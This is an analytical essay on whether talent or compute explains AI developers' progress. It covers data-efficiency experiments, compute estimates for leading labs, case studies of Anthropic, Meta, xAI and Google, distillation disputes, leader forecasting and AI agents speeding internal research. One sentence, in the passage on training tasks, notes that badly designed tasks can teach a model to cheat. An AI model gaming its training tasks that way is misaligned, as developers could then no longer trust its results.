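Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, compared the effects of better data and better model design. They took a public recipe for building a model and a public text dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on different combinations of the two, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. For models trained with 10^19 FLOP, better data had made training 12.0 times as efficient over the period, and better model design had made it 3.7 times as efficient.

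The 2019 collection of training text held about nine billion fragments from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, researchers were training programs to search the whole web for the text that would improve a model most.

Together, the two kinds of progress made training about 44 times as efficient in six years, or 1.9 times a year, far below Epoch AI's estimate of six times a year. The experiment left out reinforcement learning and companies' private methods, which could explain some of the gap, but Gundlach and colleagues would also predict a low figure for such small models.

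Patel and Han warn against concluding that model design hardly matters. Large training runs often become unstable or run out of memory, and much design research has aimed to prevent this. Its main benefit may be to let developers use more compute, which an experiment with a small, fixed compute budget cannot measure. Careful text selection may also matter less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre writing as well as good. A 10^19 FLOP training run uses one ten-millionth of the compute of a 10^26 FLOP run.

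Data counts as a resource when a company pays for it, but these collections were free. The improvement came from people who worked out how to choose better text, so at least some of the 12-fold gain is due to talent.

### Why efficient developers need chips

Finding a better method requires experiments. Suppose two laboratories have equally able researchers, and one idea in 50 makes training 3% more efficient. The first laboratory has enough chips to test 100 ideas a month, and the second has enough to test only 10. After a year, the first has found about 24 improvements and doubled its efficiency, while the second has found two or three and gained about 7%. An observer comparing their models would conclude that the first laboratory had much better researchers.

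AI companies spend most of their compute budgets on experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers with much smaller budgets, also spend far more on experiments than on training their finished models. They can read about their competitors' methods but still have to find out how to make those methods work.

Having too few chips can encourage invention, because a poorer laboratory has more reason to try an unusual method that might save compute, while a rich one risks wasting an enormous training run if the method fails. But rich laboratories can also pay more for good researchers. Epoch AI puts the pay of early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic at around $350,000 a year, about twice what DeepSeek pays after adjusting for the cost of living. If the best-equipped laboratories also hire the best people, comparing finished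 models cannot separate the effect of talent from the effect of resources.

Epoch AI guesses that training on a competitor's outputs can reduce several-fold the compute a developer needs to catch up, but that it probably cannot close a tenfold gap, even combined with better methods. The evidence is thin, and results vary widely between tests. When DeepSeek trained smaller models on the outputs of R1, one with 32 billion weights scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition, close to R1's 79.8%, while one with 1.5 billion weights scored only 28.9%.

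Whitfill and Wu studied how far a laboratory can replace chips with clever researchers, and got opposite answers from the same four companies' records for 2014 to 2024. If the two are substitutes, a company with few chips could become efficient by hiring better people, but if they are complements, its new researchers would spend much of their time waiting to run experiments.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that finding better methods depends on compute. It forecasts AI systems' time horizon, which is the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. In the model, the time horizon grows in proportion to the growth of compute, so a shortage of chips would slow progress in algorithms too. The paper does not test whether discoveries depend on chips, but it shows how much a forecast can change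 if they do.

### What researchers credit for their own success

AI researchers tend to credit skill more often than compute. *The Main Resource is the Human* (2023) reports a survey of AI researchers by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In the survey, 90% said specialized knowledge, talent or skills had contributed to their most successful projects, and 52% said large amounts of compute had.

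People tend to credit their successes to their own ability, which would inflate the first number. Researchers may also overlook equipment that everyone around them has, so that a scientist at a rich company who can easily run a large experiment remembers the idea behind it and forgets the chips. Those without such equipment usually choose projects that don't need it, so they can truthfully say that compute had little to do with their best work. The survey asked about successes, so a researcher who abandoned a promising idea for lack of chips would have had no reason to mention it.

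Respondents could choose both skill and compute, so their answers do not show that skill matters more. At least 42% chose both, since the two figures add up to 142%. If nearly every good project needs skilled people, their skill does not explain why one laboratory's best project beat another's.

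## How AI companies with different mixes of talent and compute fared in 2025 and 2026

The companies' results help somewhat to separate the value of skill from the value of equipment, which surveys of researchers cannot do. At the end of 2024, Anthropic, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI had similar computing power. Two years later, Anthropic had the highest-scoring model on a leading independent index and was renting chips from xAI's parent company.

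### Five developers compared

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American developers had for research, training and serving customers. The unit is the H100 equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains the method and adds estimates for 2024. The scores come from Artificial Analysis (2026), a testing firm whose index combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) updates the ranking to mid-November.

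| Developer | Compute, end of 2024 | Compute, end of 2025 | Best model, October 27, 2026 | Best model, mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1,743,000 | 57 | 62 |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 50 | 60 |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 58 | Highest score |
| Meta | 248,000 | 996,000 | Not in top six | Not in top four |
| xAI | 203,000 | 615,000 | Not in top six | Not in top four |

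The compute figures are rough. OpenAI has disclosed how much electricity its chips use, but the main evidence for Anthropic is a memo that OpenAI wrote for its own investors, which put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts. Epoch AI allowed for error in that figure and multiplied power by the efficiency of Anthropic's chips:

1,377 megawatts × 865 H100 equivalents per megawatt ≈ 1.19 million

Google and Meta do not disclose what share of their chips goes to their AI laboratories, so DeepMind's total for 2025 could be from 1.0 to 2.5 million. Comparable counts of research staff do not exist. Epoch AI explains that its figure for Google covers only the main AI division, while its figure for OpenAI includes many support staff.

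Compute at the end of 2024 does not explain why Anthropic finished so far ahead of Meta and xAI. Anthropic had a head start in research. Former OpenAI employees had founded it in 2021, two years before Musk founded xAI, and its models were already among the best. Compute at the end of 2025 matched later standing better. The three developers with the most compute at that point had the three best models in November 2026, though not in the same order.

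The ranking is unstable. A new model raised Google's best score by ten points in three weeks. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used a different set of tests and ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first.

### How research success paid for chips

At the end of 2023, a year after it released ChatGPT, OpenAI had about 0.2 gigawatts of computing capacity. By the end of 2025 it had 1.9 gigawatts. Its computing power grew even more, about 17-fold, because newer chips do more with the same electricity. OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in November 2025 that its commitments came to about $1.4 trillion over eight years. The company later told investors to expect about $600 billion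 in spending by 2030.

Anthropic also increased its spending on compute and infrastructure, from a smaller base. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts this spending at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. In 2025 Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing, about 42% of OpenAI's total.

Customers were already moving toward Anthropic by then. Epoch AI found that after each company reached $1 billion in annualized revenue, Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold a year and OpenAI's grew 3.4-fold, although Anthropic's growth slowed to sevenfold after July 2025. Anthropic's products therefore gained on OpenAI's while Anthropic had less compute, and it got most of its chips later. This is the best evidence from these years that a research lead can attract resources, rather than resources producing the lead.

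Anthropic was well funded, though. Its 2025 compute bill exceeded its revenue of about $4.5 billion, and investors covered the difference. It may also have been closer to OpenAI in research compute than in total compute. OpenAI used about half its compute to serve customers in 2025, while Anthropic spent most of its compute budget on research and training. If Anthropic's research share was 60%, it had about 710,000 H100 equivalents for research, compared with OpenAI's 870,000.

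Dario Amodei described Anthropic's lower spending as prudent and said that some competitors were taking too much risk. Investors seemed to agree. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that demand for OpenAI's shares had weakened as its compute spending grew. But taekim, in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, argued that Anthropic had underestimated demand and would suffer for it. Anthropic's good models had attracted more customers than its own chips could serve, and in May 2026 it agreed to rent chips from SpaceX for $15 billion a year, more than twice its entire cloud bill for 2025.

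### What Meta's money bought

After its Llama 4 models disappointed users in April 2025, Meta spent money to try to catch up with its competitors. It never released Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, which it had trained on 32,000 H100 chips. Meta probably had at least as much compute for AI research as Anthropic, so a shortage of chips does not explain the failure.

Two months later Meta paid $14.3 billion for a stake in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, mainly to hire its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta offered leading researchers packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and sometimes more than $1 billion. By the end of June 2025 it had reportedly hired at least 14 researchers from competitors, most from OpenAI.

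Meta also spent heavily on equipment and data. By July 2026 it was building five data center sites of more than a gigawatt each. About 3,000 of its engineers were working full-time on tasks for reinforcement learning, and the company had started recording employees' screens to make those tasks more realistic.

Meta's first result, Muse Spark, came in April 2026, ten months after the Scale AI deal. It trailed DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, two Chinese models that anyone could download, on most tests. Meta then improved quickly. In early September, Muse Spark 1.3 scored 62 on the version of the Artificial Analysis index then in use, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026). Only two Claude models scored higher. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave OpenAI's new model 61.

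Meta released Muse Wonder and a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full, on October 12. Wang called them "true frontier models" in an interview for *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* (Fried, 2026). The first independent score supported that claim. Chen (2026) reports in *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* that Muse Wonder Full scored 56, two points behind Claude Opus 5.5 and three ahead of GPT-6 Astra.

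Two weeks later Artificial Analysis changed its index so that tests with private questions or answers made up 60% of the score. No Meta model ranked in the top six on the new version. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) gives Muse Wonder 44, well below Claude Opus 5.5's 58, although the stronger Muse Wonder Full may have done better. Developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not, so the lower ranking may mean that Meta was never as close to the leaders as it seemed. The new index also tests different skills, such as doing scientific research on a computer, and Meta may simply have paid less attention to those.

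Meta bought both talent and compute, so its progress doesn't show which mattered more. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) attributes the model's better performance on unfamiliar tasks to a larger, stronger base model, which took a great deal of compute to train. But Meta also had plenty of chips when it made Llama 4, so its new staff and methods probably explain much of the improvement. In 16 months, Meta's spending took it from an embarrassing failure to close behind the leaders.

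### Why SpaceX rents chips to its competitors

xAI is the clearest case of a company that had the chips but not the lead. It had 100,000 H100 chips running at its Colossus 1 data center in Memphis by September 2024, little more than a year after Musk founded the company. Its Grok 4 model briefly topped a leading independent ranking in July 2025, so heavy spending did get it to the front for a time. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in early 2026, and then began renting out the chips:

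| Customer | Start in 2026 | What it rents | Monthly rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May | All of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 | $1.25 billion |
| Google | October | 110,000 chips | $920 million |
| Reflection AI, a start-up | Not stated | A smaller amount | $150 million |

The three contracts come to almost $28 billion a year. Excluding Anthropic's share of Colossus 1, SpaceX still had about 1.1 million H100 equivalents for its own AI work in mid-2026. This was close to what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025, so SpaceX was still competing.

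Musk has given some support to the view that xAI could not keep up. *Sell compute because we can't compete* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that he warned that renting out chips might pay better than developing new AI, and told engineers they could be fired for wasting chips. Musk was trying to make his staff more careful and may have exaggerated, though the words in the headline sound like an admission of defeat.

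Technical problems may also explain why SpaceX rented out Colossus 1. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble connecting Colossus 1 to two other sites more than ten miles away. Connection delays, an aging network and a mixture of chip generations made the site hard to use for training Grok. These problems would matter less to a tenant running models for customers, because answering a query does not require chips at several sites to work together. They do not explain the Google contract, which apparently covers newer chips.

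The price suggests a simpler motive. Google's 110,000 chips are probably equivalent to about 280,000 H100s, which makes the rent

$920 million ÷ (280,000 × 730 hours) ≈ $4.50 per H100 equivalent per hour

In August 2025, long contracts were priced between $1.30 and $1.60. Google may be paying for services besides the chips, but many companies would rent out some of their chips at close to three times that rate.

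SpaceX now gets more than half its income from renting out chips. Like Perkin-Elmer, which sold sequencing machines to both sides of the genome race, it owned equipment the leaders needed. But its rental profit is hard to separate from Grok's weakness, because a chip earns more for a developer whose models customers want. If Grok had been as popular as Claude, SpaceX would have had more reason to keep the chips for itself.

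### Chinese developers and the distillation dispute

On some measures, Moonshot, a Chinese start-up, came closer to the leaders than Meta or xAI did. Its Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 on the October index. Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model's weights but had not yet done so. The best models with public weights scored 32. Kimi also scored 67% on a test of command-line tasks, the highest of any model.

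It did worse on a test of scientific research tasks, scoring 34% compared with 63% for GPT-6 Astra. On Artificial Analysis's overall index it was 12 points behind the leader, whereas the best open-weight model had been three points behind on the previous version of the index. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models are six to seven months behind the closed ones in hacking ability.

According to *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), Epoch AI has not yet published compute estimates for Chinese developers, but they have less money to spend. The six leading Chinese AI companies earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Kan and colleagues think these companies have too little compute to reach the frontier. The final training run alone for DeepSeek's V3 model cost $5.6 million, and DeepSeek had already shown that a developer with fewer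 chips could stay within months of the frontier.

American officials say that part of this success comes from distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The weaker developer then benefits from the compute and research behind the stronger model. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both place restrictions on using their models' outputs to build competing models.

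In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed American official said that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers described it as one factor among several. Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique, and it is not in itself illegal.

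If the American official is right, Chinese developers' results are weaker evidence of their researchers' skill, and the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic bought has also been helping their competitors. The test results are mixed evidence. Kimi did well on familiar tests and worse on private ones, which might happen if a model was trained largely by imitation, but also if its developer had tuned it to public tests. Imitation alone would not easily explain how Kimi beat every American model at command-line work. Epoch AI's guess that distillation cannot close a large gap in compute is consistent with distillation being one factor among several.

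Alibaba cannot freely buy the best American chips, but it is one of China's richest technology companies and has its own cloud computing business, so any success it had should not count as evidence that talent beats money.

### Google, Amazon and Microsoft

Owning the most chips has not put the large cloud companies ahead in the AI race. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic owned hardly any of the chips they used. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's chips, nearly all rented, amounted to only 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute.

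Amazon and Microsoft, however, chose to supply the leaders as well as compete with them, so they can make money from AI without having the best model and are not a fair test of what money can do. Amazon built a campus in Indiana with about 470,000 H100 equivalents, which Anthropic probably has to itself. Anthropic also pays its cloud partners a share of the revenue when they sell access to its models. That share came to $360 million in 2025. Microsoft for years kept 80% of the revenue when it sold access to OpenAI's models, and since April 2026 it has kept all of it.

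Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to build a product of its own, GitHub Copilot, which had an early lead among AI tools for programmers. Kan and colleagues think Microsoft squandered that lead, despite having money, customers and access to some of the best models in the world.

Google has many researchers and chips. It owned about five million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, and DeepMind probably used about half of those already running. Yet Google's best model was third in mid-November 2026, even though a company with plenty of both talent and compute should be the favorite if the two are complements. About half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers, including Anthropic. Unlike a start-up, Google also has to choose between research and other profitable uses for its chips, such as advertising and search.

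### Small companies with famous founders

Two start-ups come close to testing how far talent can go without much compute. Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's creators, left OpenAI and co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. The company raised about $3 billion in its first year. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines in early 2025 with several well-known colleagues and raised about $2 billion that summer.

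Neither Safe Superintelligence nor Thinking Machines had a model among the leaders in the fall of 2026. Safe Superintelligence said from the start that it would not sell products before reaching its goal, so public rankings may be a poor measure of its research. Thinking Machines is a more informative case, but it lost some of its best people. Co-founder Andrew Tulloch and at least three other members of the founding team went to Meta, and two more co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI in January 2026.

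These sums would have been enormous for a start-up in any earlier race, but at the rate Anthropic was spending on compute in the third quarter of 2026, $2 billion would last about 18 days. Unlike the Wrights, even the most gifted founder today needs a sponsor who can pay for chips on this scale.

### What researchers' pay reveals

Meta's offers to researchers seem to reflect how much companies spend on compute, rather than a belief that talent is worth more than compute. Suppose a researcher receives $300 million over four years, or $75 million a year. A company that spends $40 billion a year on compute, about Anthropic's recent rate, would recover that pay if the researcher made its compute 0.2% more productive, while a company that spends $1 billion would need a 7.5% improvement. Salaries have risen along with the price of computing equipment, as one would expect if talent and compute are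 complements.

Researchers care about compute as well as pay. While recruiting in 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised "by far the greatest compute per researcher". A large supply of AI chips can therefore help a company attract talent even before it uses them to train a model.

Companies also compete for people who aren't researchers. In April 2026, Meta hired three leaders of the team that arranged OpenAI's computing capacity. One of them had left by July because of problems with the culture of Meta's infrastructure division.

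Pay is an imperfect measure of what a researcher adds. A company may make a huge offer to weaken a competitor, or to persuade other researchers to follow a famous colleague. Meta was also recovering from a public failure, so it probably had to pay more than Anthropic or OpenAI would have for the same person.

### Cases that point to organization

A shortage of talent or compute is hard to accept as the explanation for how Meta, xAI and Google fared. Meta had able researchers and a huge cluster when it produced Llama 4. xAI built Colossus 1 very quickly but then had difficulty using it together with its other sites. Google's competitive position changed far more in the fall of 2026 than its staff or chips could have changed in that time.

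Anthropic also rose partly because it focused on programming, which businesses were willing to pay for. Kan and colleagues write that Anthropic bought coding tasks for reinforcement learning more aggressively than any competitor, while its own engineers wrote more. A decent task can cost over $5,000, but richer competitors could have bought the same tasks and were slower to do so.

Almost any failure can be blamed on bad management afterward, so predictions are a better test of whether organization explains the results. In July 2026 Kan and colleagues judged that Meta had the best chance among the large technology companies of catching up with Anthropic and OpenAI, because it alone was on track to have first-rate data, talent and compute. They thought Google had faded. By mid-November Google, not Meta, was within a few points of the lead, but it is too early to call the forecast wrong because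 they did not expect Meta to catch up before the end of the year.

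## Forecasting which AI developers will lead

The journalist 卜 reported in *SemiAnalysis：Meta AI有望半年内超越谷歌，与OpenAI、Anthropic形成三足鼎立* that SemiAnalysis, the research firm where Kan and colleagues work, predicted in July 2026 that Meta would overtake Google in frontier AI within six months. By early September, Meta had a model that scored higher than any of Google's on Artificial Analysis's index. By mid-November, the index had different tests, Google had a better model, and Meta was behind again. As 卜 reports it, the prediction doesn't specify an index or whether Meta had to stay ahead, so a supporter and a critic could both claim to be right.

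The six months end in early January 2027. If the prediction is about who leads on that day, it will probably fail unless Meta releases a much better model by then. SemiAnalysis also thought that Google might drop out of the top group permanently if Meta kept spending at the same rate, and Google's recovery counts against that. Kan and colleagues said they would be much less confident in Meta if it signed a long contract to sell its compute with no right to take it back, closed its new group that writes training tasks, or let its top researchers leave.

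A forecast is easier to score if it names a measure, a date and a probability. Forecasters often use the Brier score:

score = (probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave Meta a 70% chance of success would score 0.09 if Meta succeeded and 0.49 if it failed. Answering 50% to every question always scores 0.25, so a forecaster with a higher average would have done better by doing that.

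### Choosing a measure

At the end of 2025, Google had the highest score on Epoch AI's capability index, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 led on METR's measure of the length of programming tasks a model can complete. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-5.2 kept that lead until February 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached tasks that take a person 12 hours, twice as long as those GPT-5.2 could complete.

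Epoch AI's index estimates each test's difficulty as well as each model's capability, so it can compare models that were given different tests. Epoch AI acknowledges that a single number oversimplifies what a model can do. A company could lead the index and still rank second in programming, even if programming is what its customers pay for.

Revenue shows what customers value, but it depends on the business as well as the model. 卜 reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion in March 2026 and more than $60 billion by July. OpenAI had over 900 million free users, who cost it about $0.70 each per month, or roughly $7.6 billion a year. A ranking by number of users would favor OpenAI, but SemiAnalysis expected Anthropic to make an operating profit in the third quarter and OpenAI to have a loss about equal to its revenue.

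Revenue also changes more smoothly than test scores, so it is easier to extrapolate, but the date when one company will overtake another is still quite uncertain. If a company has four times its rival's revenue and grows threefold a year, a rival growing tenfold a year would catch up in about 14 months, but would need about 20 if its growth slowed to sevenfold.

The best measure of a developer's strength may be its unreleased models, because its researchers are already using them. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that Anthropic's public models alone could support the view that progress jumped once in 2026 and otherwise kept its old pace, but the company's internal models make a general acceleration much clearer. Outsiders can seldom check forecasts about unreleased models, however, because developers choose what to disclose.

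### How often the leader stays ahead

Epoch AI's dated scores make it possible to check how long leads lasted from the release of GPT-4 to the end of 2025:

| Lead began | Developer | Model | Score | Days in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 14, 2023 | OpenAI | GPT-4 | 125.8 | 352 |
| February 29, 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 126.6 | 40 |
| April 9, 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo | 127.3 | 45 |
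| May 24, 2024 | Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 132.3 | 111 |
| September 12, 2024 | OpenAI | o1-mini | 136.4 | 209 |
| April 9, 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.0 | 7 |
| April 16, 2025 | OpenAI | o3 | 146.8 | 216 |
| November 18, 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | Still leading at the end of 2025 |

A forecaster who predicted at the start of every quarter from April 2023 that the current leader would still be ahead would have been right in five of ten cases after six months and in three of eight after twelve. With three serious candidates, guessing at random would be right a third of the time, so knowing the current leader was somewhat useful for predicting the leader six months later and almost useless for predicting the leader a year later. Giving the leader a 90% chance of still being ahead after six months would have produced an average Brier score of 0.41, much worse than saying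 50% every time.

Always naming OpenAI would have worked better. That forecast would have been correct in seven of ten cases after six months and five of eight after twelve. OpenAI led for about 80% of the period and usually regained the lead within months of losing it. But nobody in early 2023 could have known to follow this rule, and by the fall of 2026 Anthropic was ahead on Artificial Analysis's index.

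These counts are too small to support firm conclusions. The periods overlap, so ten cases contain much less information than ten separate races would. The error ranges of the old and new leaders' scores overlap at every change, so some of the changes may not have been real. The six-month count also depends heavily on one date. Epoch AI labels a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro "Mar 2025" but dates it April 9. Moving it to March would make Google the leader on April 1 and reduce the count from five of ten to three of ten.

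### Whether compute predicts the next leader

The rival rule, that whoever has the most compute will lead next, is even harder to test because comparable estimates exist for only two dates. At the end of 2024, Google DeepMind had an estimated 9% more compute than OpenAI. OpenAI led six months later, and Google led after twelve. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had the most compute, but Anthropic was leading in November 2026. The rule was right once in three attempts, as was betting on the current leader at the same dates. The 9% gap in 2024 is far smaller than the likely error in the estimates, so the first two results could easily have been reversed.

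A weaker version of the rule did better. In all three cases, the later leader was among the three developers with the most compute at the start. This could still be luck, since three developers picked at random from the five would include the later leader 60% of the time. But it suggests using compute to shortlist contenders and something else to choose among them.

A reasonable starting forecast for mid-May 2027 would give Anthropic a 45% chance of having the highest-scoring released model on Artificial Analysis's index, OpenAI and Google a combined 45%, and all other developers 10%. No developer outside these three led Epoch AI's index between March 2023 and the end of 2025, although xAI briefly topped another ranking. A forecaster who knows more about a coming model should adjust these probabilities.

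### Indicators and how they mislead

Compute under contract is easy to observe because data centers are enormous and companies announce their deals, but it is harder to predict how the chips will be used. Kan and colleagues projected that Meta would have more AI compute than either OpenAI or Anthropic by the end of 2026, but that a meaningful part of it would be used to select posts and advertisements for Meta's users. Counting only the sites they could assign to Meta's AI laboratory, they thought Meta would have about as much training compute as the two leaders. Companies can also rent their chips to other developers, as SpaceX did with Anthropic and Google.

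Past efficiency is an unreliable measure of a developer's talent. Mertens and colleagues estimate that Nvidia and Microsoft are more efficient than the companies with the best models. Efficiency also changes when a company changes its methods, and a developer that was wasteful in 2024 may since have hired people who know more efficient ones.

Moves by well-known researchers deserve attention because know-how moves with people. But a departure may mean that a laboratory is failing or only that a competitor offered more money. Meta spent more than $1 billion to buy out a venture fund run by Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, according to Kan and colleagues, on top of its deal for Scale AI. That spending shows how much Meta wanted to catch up, but not how well its new employees would work together.

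How quickly revenue responds to a better model depends on how a company charges. 卜 reports that 75% to 85% of Anthropic's revenue came from customers who pay for what they use, whereas more than 65% of OpenAI's came from subscriptions in early 2026. A programmer paying by usage who prefers a new model can send it more work the same day, but a subscriber may keep paying for months out of habit. The same improvement might therefore affect Anthropic's revenue sooner than OpenAI's.

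Spending on training tasks is a less familiar indicator. Mercor, a company that hires experts to write such tasks, logged about 2.5 million hours of their work in the second quarter of 2026, equivalent to about 4,800 people working full-time. Meta assigned 3,000 engineers to similar work, an effort in the same range. Outsiders can count the people but can't judge the quality of the tasks, which matters because a badly designed task can teach a model to cheat.

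### Agents inside the laboratories

All of these indicators assume that a company has to recruit people to do its research. AI developers now use their own models for much of that work. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

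OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report with the same main title, estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, so the increase could understate progress if they have begun choosing harder ones.

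The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Over 250 working days, that is $600,000, well above the roughly $350,000 that OpenAI pays early-career researchers. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the heaviest use at $23,000 a day, or almost $6 million a year. OpenAI's own cost is presumably lower than its list prices, but it could otherwise have used the chips to serve customers or run experiments. A growing share of what OpenAI spends on research skill now goes to compute.

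OpenAI does not expect its overall progress to rise as fast as these figures, because research has many possible bottlenecks. OpenAI also says that people still set its priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

### How much AI has sped up Anthropic

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes an 11-week investigation by METR, an independent evaluator, into whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR examined internal test results, training compute and staffing data, and interviewed about 15 employees. It found that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

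The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyzed the tests, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR acknowledges that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Still, the result surprised people who had studied the subject. Mowshowitz notes that AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

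Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubling would imply for the researchers themselves. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation. Overall progress comes partly from training compute, so better methods must be arriving two to three times as fast. If labor and experimental compute matter equally, then

rate of discovery = labor^0.5 × experimental compute^0.5

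With the same compute, the rate of discovering methods grows with the square root of labor, so tripling it takes nine times the labor. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times the labor, since the easiest improvements run out sooner when progress is faster. Anthropic employees informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times, though people are often poor judges of their own productivity. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved as much by hiring, no matter how many people it added.

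That calculation holds experimental compute fixed, but an economist would expect Anthropic to have increased it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers suddenly get more done has good reason to buy them more chips for experiments. In the model Tadepalli uses, labor has an exponent of 0.55 and research compute 0.45, so doubling both doubles progress, but doubling labor alone raises it only 1.46-fold. Allowing for the extra chips reduces AI's share of the speed-up from 80% to less than half.

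Tadepalli's objection concerns the chips that run experiments, so METR's finding about training compute does not answer it. The disagreement resembles the one over whether researchers and compute are substitutes. If Tadepalli is right, automated researchers make chips more valuable, and a developer with excellent agents but little experimental compute will soon have agents waiting for chips.

### A test of research judgment

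Research skill includes deciding which experiments are worth running, as well as writing code. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well AI models make these decisions. They created eight problems in AI research, such as choosing training data, and recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at places like OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Each person or model proposed experiments to the same AI programmer, which ran them and reported the results. Everyone had up to 40 hours on one H100 chip for each problem.

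Jaffe and Sherburn measured efficiency by how much computing time each participant needed:

efficiency = expert's computing time ÷ model's computing time to reach the same score

If the best human needed 40 hours to reach a score and a model needed 20, the model's efficiency was 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 against the best human attempt at each problem. The uncertainty range is 1.15 to 4.37, so Opus 5.5 was probably better than the experts, but by how much is unclear. The efficiency of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

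The quality of the models' final answers improved more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. Recent models have mainly become quicker at reaching a good result. They were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from chance. The strongest human participants measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored any gain smaller than that variation, which Claude Fable 5.1 rarely did.

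None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that did not already exist in published research. None of the experts' submissions did either, so this is weaker evidence of a human advantage than it appears. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent much.

Real research is also messier than the test. When the test withheld the scoring method in four problems, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. Participants also did not choose their own problems, so TasteVal does not measure whether a model would avoid Langley's mistake of working on engines before control.

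### Two ways the race could change

If developers sell their best models, companies will be able to buy research skill more directly than ever. An average TasteVal run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert. A rich company with mediocre staff could rent the equivalent of thousands of capable researchers overnight, without recruiting anyone or waiting for a new team to learn to work together. It might also get better judgment from the same model by paying for more thinking. Making Opus 5.0 think much longer between experiments raised its efficiency 1.38-fold for 53% more money, though the uncertainty range includes no improvement.

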